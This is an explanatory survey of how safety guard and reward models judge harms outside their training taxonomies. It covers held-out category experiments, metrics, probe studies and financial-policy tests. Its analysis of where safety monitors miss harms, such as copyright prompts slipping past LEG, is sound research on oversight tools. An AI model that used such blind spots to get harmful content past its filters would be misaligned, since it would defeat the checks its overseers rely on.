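# How reward models and guard models judge harms their training categories did not cover

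## How safety judges learn harm categories, and what an unseen harm is

Companies that run chatbots and other products on large language models need to tell harmful text from harmless text at scale, and they mostly use other models to do it. Developers collect requests and replies, pay people to sort them into categories such as violence, hate speech or privacy violation, and train a model to reproduce the sorting. The list of categories, with its definitions, is called a harm taxonomy. Someone has to write it before training starts, and no one can anticipate every harm. A taxonomy may have no entry for a reply that helps someone pirate a film, or for an AI agent that emails a customer file to the wrong firm. How the judging model handles such a case depends on whether it learned from its examples a general idea of harm that covers the new case, or only the surface features of the listed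 harms.

### Scoring in training, filtering in use

Developers use judging models at two stages, starting with training, when a reward model scores a chatbot's replies so that the chatbot can be trained to produce higher-scoring ones. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model learns from annotators, who pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts its scores until they predict those picks. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives 88%.

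Using a single score for helpfulness and harm is awkward because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the most harmful one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained one model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. A cost model is a reward model in which a higher score means more harm. Theirs also learned from pairs of replies, with the more harmful reply as the "winner". Each reply was also labeled safe or unsafe, and a second term in the training objective pushed the scores of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. They then trained a chatbot to maximize its helpfulness score while keeping its average cost under a limit. The weight of the penalty for cost grew whenever the average exceeded that limit.

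The training labels depend on a list of harm categories. Dai and colleagues took their annotation method from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which collected 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, each judged by about three people. Crowdworkers first checked each pair against 14 harm categories and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the replies to each question, always placing safe replies above unsafe ones. Under these rules, a reply whose only fault lies outside the 14 categories counts as safe, though annotators may have treated such replies differently in practice. The labels and rankings are noisy even for harms on the list. Workers agreed on the safe/unsafe label 82% of the time, but on which reply was less harmful only 61% of the time.

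A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt, a reply or an agent's action safe or unsafe while the system is in use, so that the operator can block what it flags. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made an early one. An in-house red team (people whose job is to provoke bad behaviour) labelled 13,997 prompts and their replies under six categories, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. The guard receives the category list and a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the unsafe case by the codes of the violated categories. The probability of that first word also serves as a harm score. The data covered the six categories very unevenly, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and 89 for suicide and self-harm.

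A guard's base model is the general instruction-following model that developers fine-tune to make the guard, or the closest counterpart to that model. Researchers often compare the two because the difference in their results shows what the safety training added or took away.

### What is on the lists

Many current guards borrow hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks. Its working group spent ten weeks on a first hazard taxonomy, interviewing 12 civil society experts and reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). The 14 hazards sometimes attributed to MLCommons are the categories of Llama Guard 3, a later Meta guard. They consist of 13 MLCommons hazards and one that Meta added for abuse of code-running tools, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page. Version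 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) present in *AILuminate*, has 12 hazards, with election advice included in a wider advice category.

The table compares the 14 categories in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* documentation with the 14 in BeaverTails and the four targeted in Google's *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, 2024). Google's team defined six harm types and trained on all six, but generated data and reported results for only four. The other two, violence and profanity, had 70 and 40 examples in a test set of 4,500. Each row lines up the most similar categories, but the matches are loose.

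| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes; Indiscriminate Weapons | Violence, Aiding and Abetting, Incitement; Terrorism, Organized Crime; Animal Abuse | Dangerous Content |
| Non-Violent Crimes | Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft; Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance | none |
| Hate | Hate Speech, Offensive Language; Discrimination, Stereotype, Injustice | Hate Speech; Harassment |
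| Sexual Content; Sex Crimes | Sexually Explicit, Adult Content | Sexually Explicit Information |
| Child Exploitation | Child Abuse | none |
| Self-Harm | Self-Harm | part of Dangerous Content |
| Privacy | Privacy Violation | none |
| Intellectual Property | none | none |
| Defamation; Specialized Advice; Elections; Code Interpreter Abuse | none | none |
| none | Non-Violent Unethical Behavior; Controversial Topics, Politics; Misinformation on ethics, laws and safety | none |

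Every list of harm categories leaves some harms out. Llama Guard 3 has no category for false claims about fire safety or for replies that teach a teenager to lie to their parents, both of which BeaverTails covers. BeaverTails has no category for medical advice given without a warning or for code that breaks out of its sandbox. ShieldGemma's four harm types don't cover leaked home addresses, phishing emails or pirated books.

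Category names are also an unreliable guide to what the data contain. None of the 14 BeaverTails names mentions copyright, yet the notes that Ji and colleagues gave their annotators put copyright issues under financial crime. A model trained on that data may therefore have seen copyright violations under another label. Taxonomies can also define the same category differently. Meta's definition of Specialized Advice rules out specialised financial, medical or legal advice altogether, while AILuminate accepts such advice if the reply includes a disclaimer.

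*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a list of harms can miss. Its annotators had 12 core categories plus an "Other" option with free text. Their write-ins filled nine further categories, among them copyright, malware, manipulation and high-risk government decisions, even though the list's designers had already consulted the main existing lists.

### A built-in list or a written policy

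One response to the holes is to stop building the list into the model. A fixed-taxonomy scorer is a guard or reward model whose notion of harm comes from training and does not depend on any policy in its prompt. An invented prompt for one might read:

> Label this reply safe or unsafe. Reply: "Sell your bond fund this week and put the money into gold."

Nothing in the prompt defines "unsafe", so the answer has to come from the training labels. A policy-reading guard gets the rule along with the content. The rule is a written policy, meaning instructions in ordinary language about what the operator forbids:

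> Policy: Replies must not tell a customer to buy, sell or hold an investment. Replies may explain how an investment works. Does this reply break the policy? Reply: "Sell your bond fund this week and put the money into gold."

Here the right answer is yes, but it would be no if the operator deleted the first rule. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026), in *DynaGuard*, built guards of this type for policies that users write themselves. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two more, which the company trained to reason from whatever policy the prompt contains. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform these two models, and that their reasoning is slow and expensive to run over all the content on a platform.

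Several well-known guards fall between the two designs. Llama Guard's prompt includes the category definitions, and ShieldGemma's includes one written principle at a time, which the model answers with "Yes" or "No". An operator can edit that text, and Inan and colleagues said their guard could adapt to other taxonomies this way. In training, though, they only dropped categories from their own list of six, changing the label to "safe" when they dropped the one that a message violated, so the model never saw a definition from another taxonomy. Only a test can show whether editing the prompt changes the model's verdicts.

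### New topics, new rules, new objects

"Unseen harm" covers at least three different situations, and a judge could cope with one and fail another.

Copyright is a new topic for a guard whose training examples covered theft, fraud and hate, but never piracy. A person who understood why theft is on the list would probably add piracy, so the guard only has to apply the same general idea of harm to a new subject. Researchers test this with a held-out category, by removing every example of one category from training and using those examples only for testing. Some tests instead use a set of categories the guard never trained on, as in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), where a small prompt classifier still performed well. The BeaverTails notes on copyright are a warning for both approaches, because removing a category's heading does not necessarily remove examples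 of that harm from the training data.

A new rule is harder, because the content may look fine to almost everybody. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy for investment firms with a category called Financial Services Impartiality. The category covers answers about whether to buy, sell or hold a financial instrument, price forecasts, rankings of instruments, and broker suggestions. A customer would consider most of these good service. A general sense of harm doesn't help here and could easily mislead the judge, so the judge needs the rule itself. Studies test whether guards can apply such rules by running them on specialist policies from fields like finance, or by using a policy counterfactual, which keeps the content the same and changes only the policy so that the correct verdict changes.

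With a new object, the judge must assess something other than text in a conversation, such as a tool call (the command by which an AI agent sends an email, deletes a file or moves money) or a flow of information. Sending a blood test result from a laboratory to the patient's doctor is routine, but sending the same result to the patient's employer is a privacy breach. Standard safety benchmarks mostly don't cover such objects. AILuminate, for instance, tests single prompts with single replies and leaves out hazards that build up over a longer exchange. Tests of agents instead use trajectories, which are full records of a task with its requests, tool calls, tool outputs and replies. New objects often come with new rules. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on trajectories under policies of 1 to 100 rules, and they point out that the same action can be judged differently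 under different policies.

Results from one kind of test don't carry over to the others. A guard that does well on a held-out category may still allow a stock tip that a bank's policy forbids, and neither result is much evidence of how it will judge tool calls. The term "unseen policy" can hide these differences. It means a policy whose categories or definitions did not appear in training, and *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) applies it both to risk categories that MLCommons lacks and to specialist interpretations of categories it includes. A single score on an "unseen policy" can therefore combine performance on new topics with performance on new rules.

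### How to read the scores

Suppose a test set holds 200 messages, 50 of them unsafe. A guard flags 40 messages, and 30 of the 40 really are unsafe.

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard caught: 30/50 = 0.60.
- The false negative rate is the share it missed, 20/50 = 0.40, always 1 minus recall.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 30/40 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which here comes to 0.67.

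Precision depends heavily on the share of unsafe items in the test. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a guard that wrongly flags 1% of safe queries in a system where one query in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the guard catches every malicious query, it blocks about 100 safe ones for each. The same guard could have very high precision on a test set that is half unsafe.

Some test sets contain only unsafe items, which makes precision uninformative. The guard has no safe messages to flag by mistake, so every flag is correct, P = 1, and the formula becomes F1 = 2R/(1 + R). Without the 150 safe messages in the example above, the guard still catches 30 of the 50 harmful ones, so recall stays at 0.60, but F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.75. On such a set, F1 is always higher than recall unless the guard catches everything or nothing. The gap is largest, at about 0.17, when recall is near 0.41,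 which is roughly where a weak guard might score on unfamiliar harms. An F1 of 0.80 corresponds to a recall of 0.67, so the guard missed a third of the harmful items.

Recall alone is less misleading on these sets, and Liu, Baldini and colleagues report only recall for the two unsafe-only benchmarks in their study. But recall can't show whether a model flags nearly everything. They found that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model with no guard training, flagged 99% of the AILuminate prompts, all of which are unsafe. On an AEGIS2.0 test set that mixes safe and unsafe prompts, its recall was 98%, but only 57% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe.

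## Experiments that remove a harm category from training

The most direct way to find out how a guard model judges a harm its training didn't cover is to remove a harm category from the training data and test the model on it. Researchers who do this know what is missing, as far as their category labels are accurate, whereas outsiders testing a released guard usually have to guess what its training data contained.

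### Four topics deleted from WildGuardMix

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Md Asiful Islam and Mihai Surdeanu ran this experiment on LEG, the small prompt classifier they introduce. LEG labels each prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. Its base version has 86 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the first Llama Guard.

The training data came from WildGuardMix, which Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) built in *WildGuard* to train their own guard. It sorts harmful prompts into 13 named subcategories plus "Other harms". Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random (copyright violations, disinformation, fraud and violence), removed all four from the training data at once, and trained LEG on the rest. The labels were still safe or unsafe, so the model never had to name a harm it had no examples of. They compared this model with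 a LEG model trained on all the data.

| Topic removed | Harmful test prompts | F1, full training | F1, topic removed | Caught, full training (inferred) | Caught, topic removed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 31 | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 | 14 |
| False or misleading information | 44 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 | 43 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 60 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 | 48 |
| Violence and physical harm | 40 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 | 40 |

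The F1 scores are from Islam and Surdeanu, and the prompt counts are from Han and colleagues. The last two columns are inferred, assuming each topic's test set holds only harmful prompts. F1 then depends on recall alone, and recall equals F1/(2 − F1). For copyright, recall is 0.775 before the deletion and 0.451 after it, and multiplying by the 31 copyright prompts gives almost exactly 24 and 14 detected prompts. All eight scores in the table give whole numbers of prompts this way, as do LEG's scores on the other ten WildGuardMix categories. With 31 prompts, the possible F1 scores are two or three points apart over most of this range, so the fit is unlikely to be luck.

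If the inferred counts are right, the guard let through 17 of 31 copyright prompts, up from 7, and its recall fell from 77% to 45%. This looks considerably worse than the 62.2 score, which Islam and Surdeanu call accuracy and describe as still reasonable for an unseen topic. On each of the other three topics, the number of prompts caught changed by at most one.

With so few examples, 14 out of 31 is compatible with a true recall of about 29% to 62%, counting sampling error alone. The whole-number counts also suggest that each score comes from one training run, since an average over several runs would rarely be a whole number.

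### What carried over

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns higher-level signals of unsafe behaviour and doesn't depend on memorized topic-specific words. Part of this seems fair. A guard trained without the violence examples caught all 40 violence prompts, so it can't have needed words that appear only in those examples. The rest is less certain, because several other things could have produced the same scores.

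The training set still contained categories closely related to three of the four deleted topics. WildGuardMix has two misinformation subcategories, and only one was deleted. The other, on material harm caused by misinformation, has 1,482 training prompts. Fraud is related to cyberattacks (1,599 prompts) and to encouraging unethical or unsafe actions (2,420), and violence is related to toxic language and hate speech (3,020). "Other harms" adds another 7,653 prompts that could be about almost anything. Copyright, the fourth topic, has no obviously related category. Han and colleagues group it under privacy with leaks of personal and organizational information, which have little in common with requests for the full text of a novel. Copyright was also the only topic on which the guard failed. These are only four data points, but the result is what one would expect if guards extend to new harms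 mainly by their resemblance to old ones.

A classifier might also recognize a removed category by its writing style. Han and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the plain (non-adversarial) synthetic prompts. One template asked for requests a language model should refuse, with a different subcategory filled in each time, and another asked for harmless prompts that sound alarming. Violence and cyberattack prompts from the first template may therefore share phrasing that real users' requests would lack, and a classifier could learn that phrasing.

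A general vocabulary of wrongdoing explains the four results about as well as a general concept of harm does. Words such as "steal", "fake" or "illegal" appear in requests about many different harms, so a guard could use them to judge a topic it had no examples of. When LEG gets a training example wrong, its training procedure adds a larger penalty if the example's words are strongly associated with the correct label across the whole training set. In a separate test of the fully trained base model, Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words that LEG was most confident were unsafe in each prompt, and F1 on WildGuardMix fell from 87.1 to 77.0. A request to reproduce a bestseller needn't contain any such word. With full training, LEG's word-marking scored 47.7 F1 on copyright and at least 67.6 on every other category. The copyright score fell to 40.4 when that category was removed from training.

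The most serious gap is the missing data on false alarms. Recall measures only how many harmful prompts a guard catches, so this guard's perfect score on violence would be the same if it had also started flagging questions about boxing. Islam and Surdeanu did test for false alarms with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They found that the base model, trained on all of WildGuardMix, wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless prompts, but they give no such figure for the model with four topics removed. XSTest also isn't matched to those topics. A suitable test for copyright would use something like the harmless example from Han and colleagues, which asks whether the user can write a sequel to a favourite book for a creative writing class.

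A smaller problem is that deleting the four topics removes about a quarter of the harmful training prompts in WildGuardMix, roughly 11,000 out of 43,000, so the guard has less harmful material to learn from overall. A control model trained without a random quarter of the harmful prompts would show how much of the copyright drop comes from this reduction. The steady scores on the other three topics suggest the effect is modest.

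### Holding out every category in turn

Four topics are too few to tell how many of the others would behave like copyright. A stricter design, usually called leave-one-category-out, holds out each category in turn. With 13 categories, the researcher trains 13 models, each on 12 categories, and tests each model on the one left out of its training. This gives a score for every category, including the awkward ones that a random draw might miss, and would take little compute for a model as small as LEG. But removing a single category leaves related ones in the training data, so a careful version would also remove them together as a group.

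Paudel and Stringhini (2025) used this design on a related problem in *LOKI*. LOKI helps investigators find scam websites by predicting which search queries will return the most of them, so it isn't a guard model. It predicts a score for each query, which is the share of returned sites that an automated scam detector flags. For example, "Double my bitcoin quickly" returned 6 scam sites out of 20, a score of 0.3, while "safe ways to buy bitcoins" returned 2, a score of 0.1.

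The researchers sorted their data into ten types of scam and used five of them in rotation. In each round they trained the model on four types, had it rank queries from the fifth, and measured the average score of the queries it ranked highest. The table compares LOKI with three alternatives. "Best possible" is the average for the queries with the highest true scores. "Best rule" is the simple heuristic that worked best for that type, such as choosing queries that contain price words or that few advertisers compete for. The plain model is a small language model trained on the query text alone. When in use, LOKI also takes only the query text as input, but it was trained partly to imitate a second model that was given descriptions of the search results.

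| Held-out scam type | Best possible | Best rule | Plain model | LOKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and fashion | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Crypto and money | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Adult and gambling | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Medical and pharmacy | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Pets and animals | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

LOKI reached between 77% and 87% of the best possible score on four of the harm types it hadn't trained on, but only 63% on shopping scams. There it only matched the best simple rule, and the plain model did worse than the rule. A study that held out only crypto and gambling would have missed the weaker result on shopping scams.

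LOKI's rotation still isn't a clean test. It has no model trained on the held-out type, so it can't be used to measure how much performance drops without those examples, which is the one thing the LEG experiment measures well. Paudel and Stringhini also chose the best version of each model using a tenth of the held-out type's data, so that type wasn't completely unseen. All five types are scams, so holding out pet scams while keeping shopping scams is more like holding out one kind of fraud than a separate harm category such as copyright.

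One of their side experiments used the 20 query expressions most associated with scams in one type of site to pick queries in another. The crypto list scored 0.17 on adult and gambling sites, the same as that type's own list. The adult and gambling list scored 0.14 on pharmacy sites, where the pharmacy list scored 0.23. Some lists therefore transferred without a lower score, even though a list of expressions has no concept of fraud. A guard's success on one held-out category is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything more abstract than a word list.

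### How few of these tests exist for guards

Category-removal experiments on guard models are rare, and LEG's experiments on four topics are the clearest published case. Follow-up work from the same group doesn't extend them. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard that writes a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe" before it decides. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces a faster version that skips most of the writing. Both papers include scores for each category and tests on datasets the guard didn't train on, but neither includes a model trained with a category removed. Researchers working on web-browsing agents have run similar experiments by holding out whole domains.

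Tests across datasets are much more common, but their results are harder to attribute to unfamiliar harms. The ARBITER model trained on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot users' prompts, scored an F1 of 82.3 on ToxicChat's own test set and 73.4 on WildGuardMix. The two datasets cover different harms, but they also differ in their annotators, prompt style and share of unsafe items, which is under 7% in ToxicChat and close to half in WildGuardMix's test set. F1 depends on that share, so even the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Deleting a category from one dataset avoids most of these problems because the rest of the data stays the same.

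*Shieldstral* (2026) takes a third approach, keeping the same harms but redrawing the category boundaries. Its training taxonomy has a single crime category with 13 finer topics under it, including drugs, fraud and hacking. The test taxonomy divides the same harms into property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes. For each of 90 test categories, a language model writes one example that fits the category and another that fits only a sibling category, and the guard has to pick the one that matches. Both examples are harmful, so flagging everything as unsafe doesn't help. The test set also comes from different language models than the training set, which reduces the problem of shared phrasing that may affect the WildGuardMix result. But the test adds no new harms, so a guard could do very well on it and still miss a harm that neither taxonomy covers.

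### Recognizing that no category fits

The LEG experiment tests only whether a guard flags the unfamiliar harm. An operator would often like to know more, because a guard that assigns every new harm to an existing category doesn't show that the list needs updating. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard to report when harmful content fits none of the categories it was given, and to propose a name for the missing one.

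ProGuard handles text, images and combinations of the two. Its larger version starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads both, and the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on about 87,000 examples. Each prompt includes a list of categories, and the researchers randomly shuffle the list or delete entries from it. If the correct category is still listed, the guard has to pick it. If not, the guard gets half a point for answering that no category fits, and up to another half point for naming the missing category well. A separate model grades the name by how close it is in meaning to a bank of synonyms for the true category, so "Deceptive Schemes and Tricks" would score well for "Fraud and Scams". Liu and colleagues also delete categories from the policy text, as part of a training method for text-only guards.

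Yu and colleagues ran the test by randomly deleting half the categories from each of several taxonomies. The table shows four taxonomies that they didn't design: AEGIS2.0 and OpenAI's moderation set for text, BeaverTails-V for text with images, and LlavaGuard for images. In each cell, the first number is the F1 for judging whether the harm is on the list, and the second is the average grade for the proposed name, from 0 to 100.

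| Model | AEGIS2.0 | OpenAI moderation | BeaverTails-V | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 63.6 / 20.3 | 67.9 / 29.1 | 63.1 / 16.0 | 66.9 / 6.0 |
| ProGuard-3B | 55.4 / 23.1 | 39.2 / 28.3 | 45.9 / 10.1 | 53.2 / 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8 / 15.8 | 27.5 / 36.5 | 43.2 / 4.9 | 19.4 / 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7 / 0.6 | 33.9 / 8.9 | 51.1 / 0.3 | 57.1 / 0.7 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, two general models without guard training, to a tendency to force harmful content into whatever categories remain. ProGuard-7B is well ahead of both on the first task, with F1 scores from 57 to 68 across all seven test sets. But a model that always answered "nothing fits" might score about as well. If deleting half the categories puts half the test items off the list, and the F1 treats "nothing fits" as the positive answer, that model would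 have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 67. Yu and colleagues don't report this baseline, and since categories differ in size, the true figure will vary from set to set. With the full list in the prompt, ProGuard-7B picks the right category for 77% of the text items in its own test set, so it isn't simply rejecting every list. Still, its F1 scores alone are weak evidence that it can detect a missing category.

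The naming grades are harder to interpret. A name scores zero unless its similarity to the synonyms passes a threshold, so an average of 20 doesn't mean that one name in five was right. The grades track human judgment to some extent, since experts shown two proposed names agreed with the grader's ranking more than 80% of the time. But ProGuard was trained on this grading formula and the general models weren't, which gives it an advantage in how it words names as well as in how well they fit the harm. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash got higher naming grades than either ProGuard model on the OpenAI and LlavaGuard sets.

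ProGuard's results provide little evidence about held-out categories in the sense that applies to LEG, because the researchers deleted headings from the list in the prompt but kept examples of those harms in the training data. A fraud example with "fraud" missing from its list might have had similar training examples where the heading was present. The test also starts from content already known to be harmful, so the guard only has to classify it and can't make the error seen in the copyright case, where it calls harmful content safe. A combined experiment would delete a harm's examples from training as well as its name from the list, then check whether the guard flags the harm, detects that no heading fits, and describes it.

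### Why a guard might recognize a harm it never trained on

LEG's results on violence and fraud need explaining because the guard had no training examples of either. One possible explanation is that language models already represent many harms in a similar way before they are trained as guards. Training on a few harms would then teach the guard to use a shared signal, and it would also detect new harms that produce that signal.

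Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for such a signal inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta. Each layer of a model turns every token of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. It computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the activations, σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and text further along that direction gets a higher harm score. The researchers trained 55 probes at each layer, one for each kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons.

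They then used singular value decomposition on a matrix of the 55 probes' weight vectors to find the vectors' main directions and how much of their total size each direction accounts for. In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95%. The probes for hate, scams and weapons were nearly identical. If a guard's base model has the same structure, a guard trained only on hate and scams could learn to read the shared direction, and a weapons request would score highly on it too. Copyright requests might lie less far along that direction, though no one has checked this for LEG, which is built on a different and much smaller language model.

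The study's design probably makes the result look cleaner than it is. Each probe learned from 10 harmful questions and 10 harmless, ordinary instructions, and the harmless 10 were the same for all 55 probes. Any feature that the harmful questions share, including the way their source dataset phrases them, would therefore push all 55 probes in the same direction. Some of the words that the probes rated most harmful are consistent with this problem. For the weapons probe at one layer, they included "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

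Accuracy was also much lower on unfamiliar data. The probes averaged 90% on held-out text from their own dataset, though the test portion for each probe amounted to only about two prompts. Combined into one classifier, they averaged 65% on harmful requests and school maths problems from other datasets. Shah and colleagues also found that harm isn't confined to a single direction. After they erased each probe's direction from the activations, new probes could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy. The study is evidence of a large shared component across harms, at least for these prompts, but much weaker evidence that this component would help a guard recognise a truly new harm.

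In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model needs to produce harmful replies. For each weight W they computed W × ∂L/∂W, where L is the model's loss on a harmful reply, meaning how improbable the model finds it. The product estimates how that loss would change if the weight were set to zero, and a strongly negative value marks a weight that helps the model write the reply. They selected the weights with the strongest effect, excluding any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the selected weights to zero. These were only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. The models then produced far less harmful material and mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest drop in following instructions.

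The researchers found the weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, and tested the altered model on others, including hate speech, physical harm, adult content and privacy violations. Harmful output fell sharply on nearly all of them. The weights found for malware and for physical harm also overlapped substantially, while their overlap with the weights for a trivia task was close to zero. When the test category was privacy, the researchers removed malware prompts about stealing personal data because those belong to both categories, a precaution the LEG experiment lacked. Deleting by label alone, as Islam and Surdeanu did, leaves any such mixed prompts in the training set under their other label.

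However, these results concern writing harmful text, while a guard's job is to recognize it. Orgad and colleagues found that their altered models could still identify a harmful request, refuse it and explain the risks, even though they had largely lost the ability to carry it out. The shared weights are therefore probably not the ones a guard relies on, and their discovery is only indirect evidence about guards. It makes a shared representation of harm more plausible in general, but it doesn't show that recognition has the same structure. A direct test would find the weights a guard uses to flag fraud, set them to zero, and see whether it still flags violence.

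## Released guard models tested on taxonomies they were not trained on

Few operators can remove a category from a guard's training data to test the effect. They download a finished guard, replace the developer's category list in its prompt with their own rules, and rely on it to judge by those rules. The first Llama Guard was released with a claim that this works.

### The original adaptation claim

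Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labeled under its own moderation categories. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all cut-offs on a classifier's harm score (a perfect classifier gets 1). With no change to its prompt, the guard scored 0.837. Giving it OpenAI's categories raised this to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. OpenAI's own moderation tool, trained on data of the same kind, scored 0.856. Inan and colleagues concluded that prompting alone is an effective way to adapt the guard to a new policy.

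The results support a weaker claim. Supplying the right category list improved AUPRC by only 0.010, so most of the guard's performance came from what it had already learned. Llama Guard's own six categories cover most of OpenAI's, which are hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subtypes. AUPRC also doesn't depend on the threshold at which the guard answers "unsafe", so a guard can rank a new harm above harmless text and still let nearly all of it through if the scores fall below that threshold.

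The paper also has no usable baseline for judging whether guard training helps or hurts on an unfamiliar policy. When Inan and colleagues gave the original Llama 2 model the same task on ToxicChat prompts, it produced malformed output, and they recorded its score as zero.

### Adding financial rules to the prompt

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the claim more stringently with their taxonomy for investment firms. They collected 10,400 queries from four red-teaming exercises on financial question-answering systems, and annotators judged that 5,898 of them violated the taxonomy. They ran each guard twice, first with its developer's categories and then with the missing financial categories added to the prompt. They also ran the guards on 649 ordinary business queries, written by specialists, that no guard should flag.

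| Guard | F1, developer's categories | F1, financial rules added | False alarms on business queries, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS (built on Llama Guard) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.0% | 32.8% |

The first Llama Guard performed worse with the extra rules. Llama Guard 3 caught about as many violations as before but raised more false alarms. Only ShieldGemma's verdicts changed much. The rules raised its recall on Financial Services Impartiality, the category for investment advice, from 0.00 to 0.73, but it also flagged a third of the ordinary business queries, which is more than a firm could tolerate.

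The F1 scores are low partly because even the expanded prompts had no category for jailbreak attempts (1,687 of the violating queries) or off-topic questions (454). A guard that followed its instructions perfectly would have missed many of these.

### Five guards and their base models

Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same Bloomberg researchers, used an updated version of this data without those two categories. This version, FinancialRisk, has 2,333 test queries in eight categories and served as their unseen policy. Their seen policy was the MLCommons taxonomy, with AEGIS2.0 and AILuminate as its test sets. They classed Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that a chatbot should refuse, as mixed because some of its 12 categories resemble MLCommons hazards and others don't.

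The five guards were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, two sizes of ShieldGemma, and IBM's Granite-Guardian. The researchers kept each guard's official prompt format and replaced only the risk definitions with each dataset's own. They also gave these definitions to a general instruction-following model from each guard's model family. The guards judged only user queries, not replies.

The term "seen" fits Llama Guard 3, which Meta aligned to the MLCommons hazards. It is a loose description for ShieldGemma, which was trained on Google's own harm types, and for Granite-Guardian, which was trained on risks from an IBM catalogue.

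| Model | AEGIS2.0 F1 (seen) | Do-Not-Answer recall (mixed) | FinancialRisk precision (unseen) | FinancialRisk recall | FinancialRisk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Base: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Base: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
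| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Base: Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Base: Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Base: Granite-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

On FinancialRisk, four of the five guards have a lower F1 than their base models, by 3 to 16 points. The smallest guard has a higher F1 than its base model, 0.58 against 0.54, but this is only slightly better than flagging every query. The base model flags almost everything, and 38% of what it flags is unsafe, so the unsafe share of the test set must be close to 38%. Flagging every query would therefore give an F1 of about 0.55.

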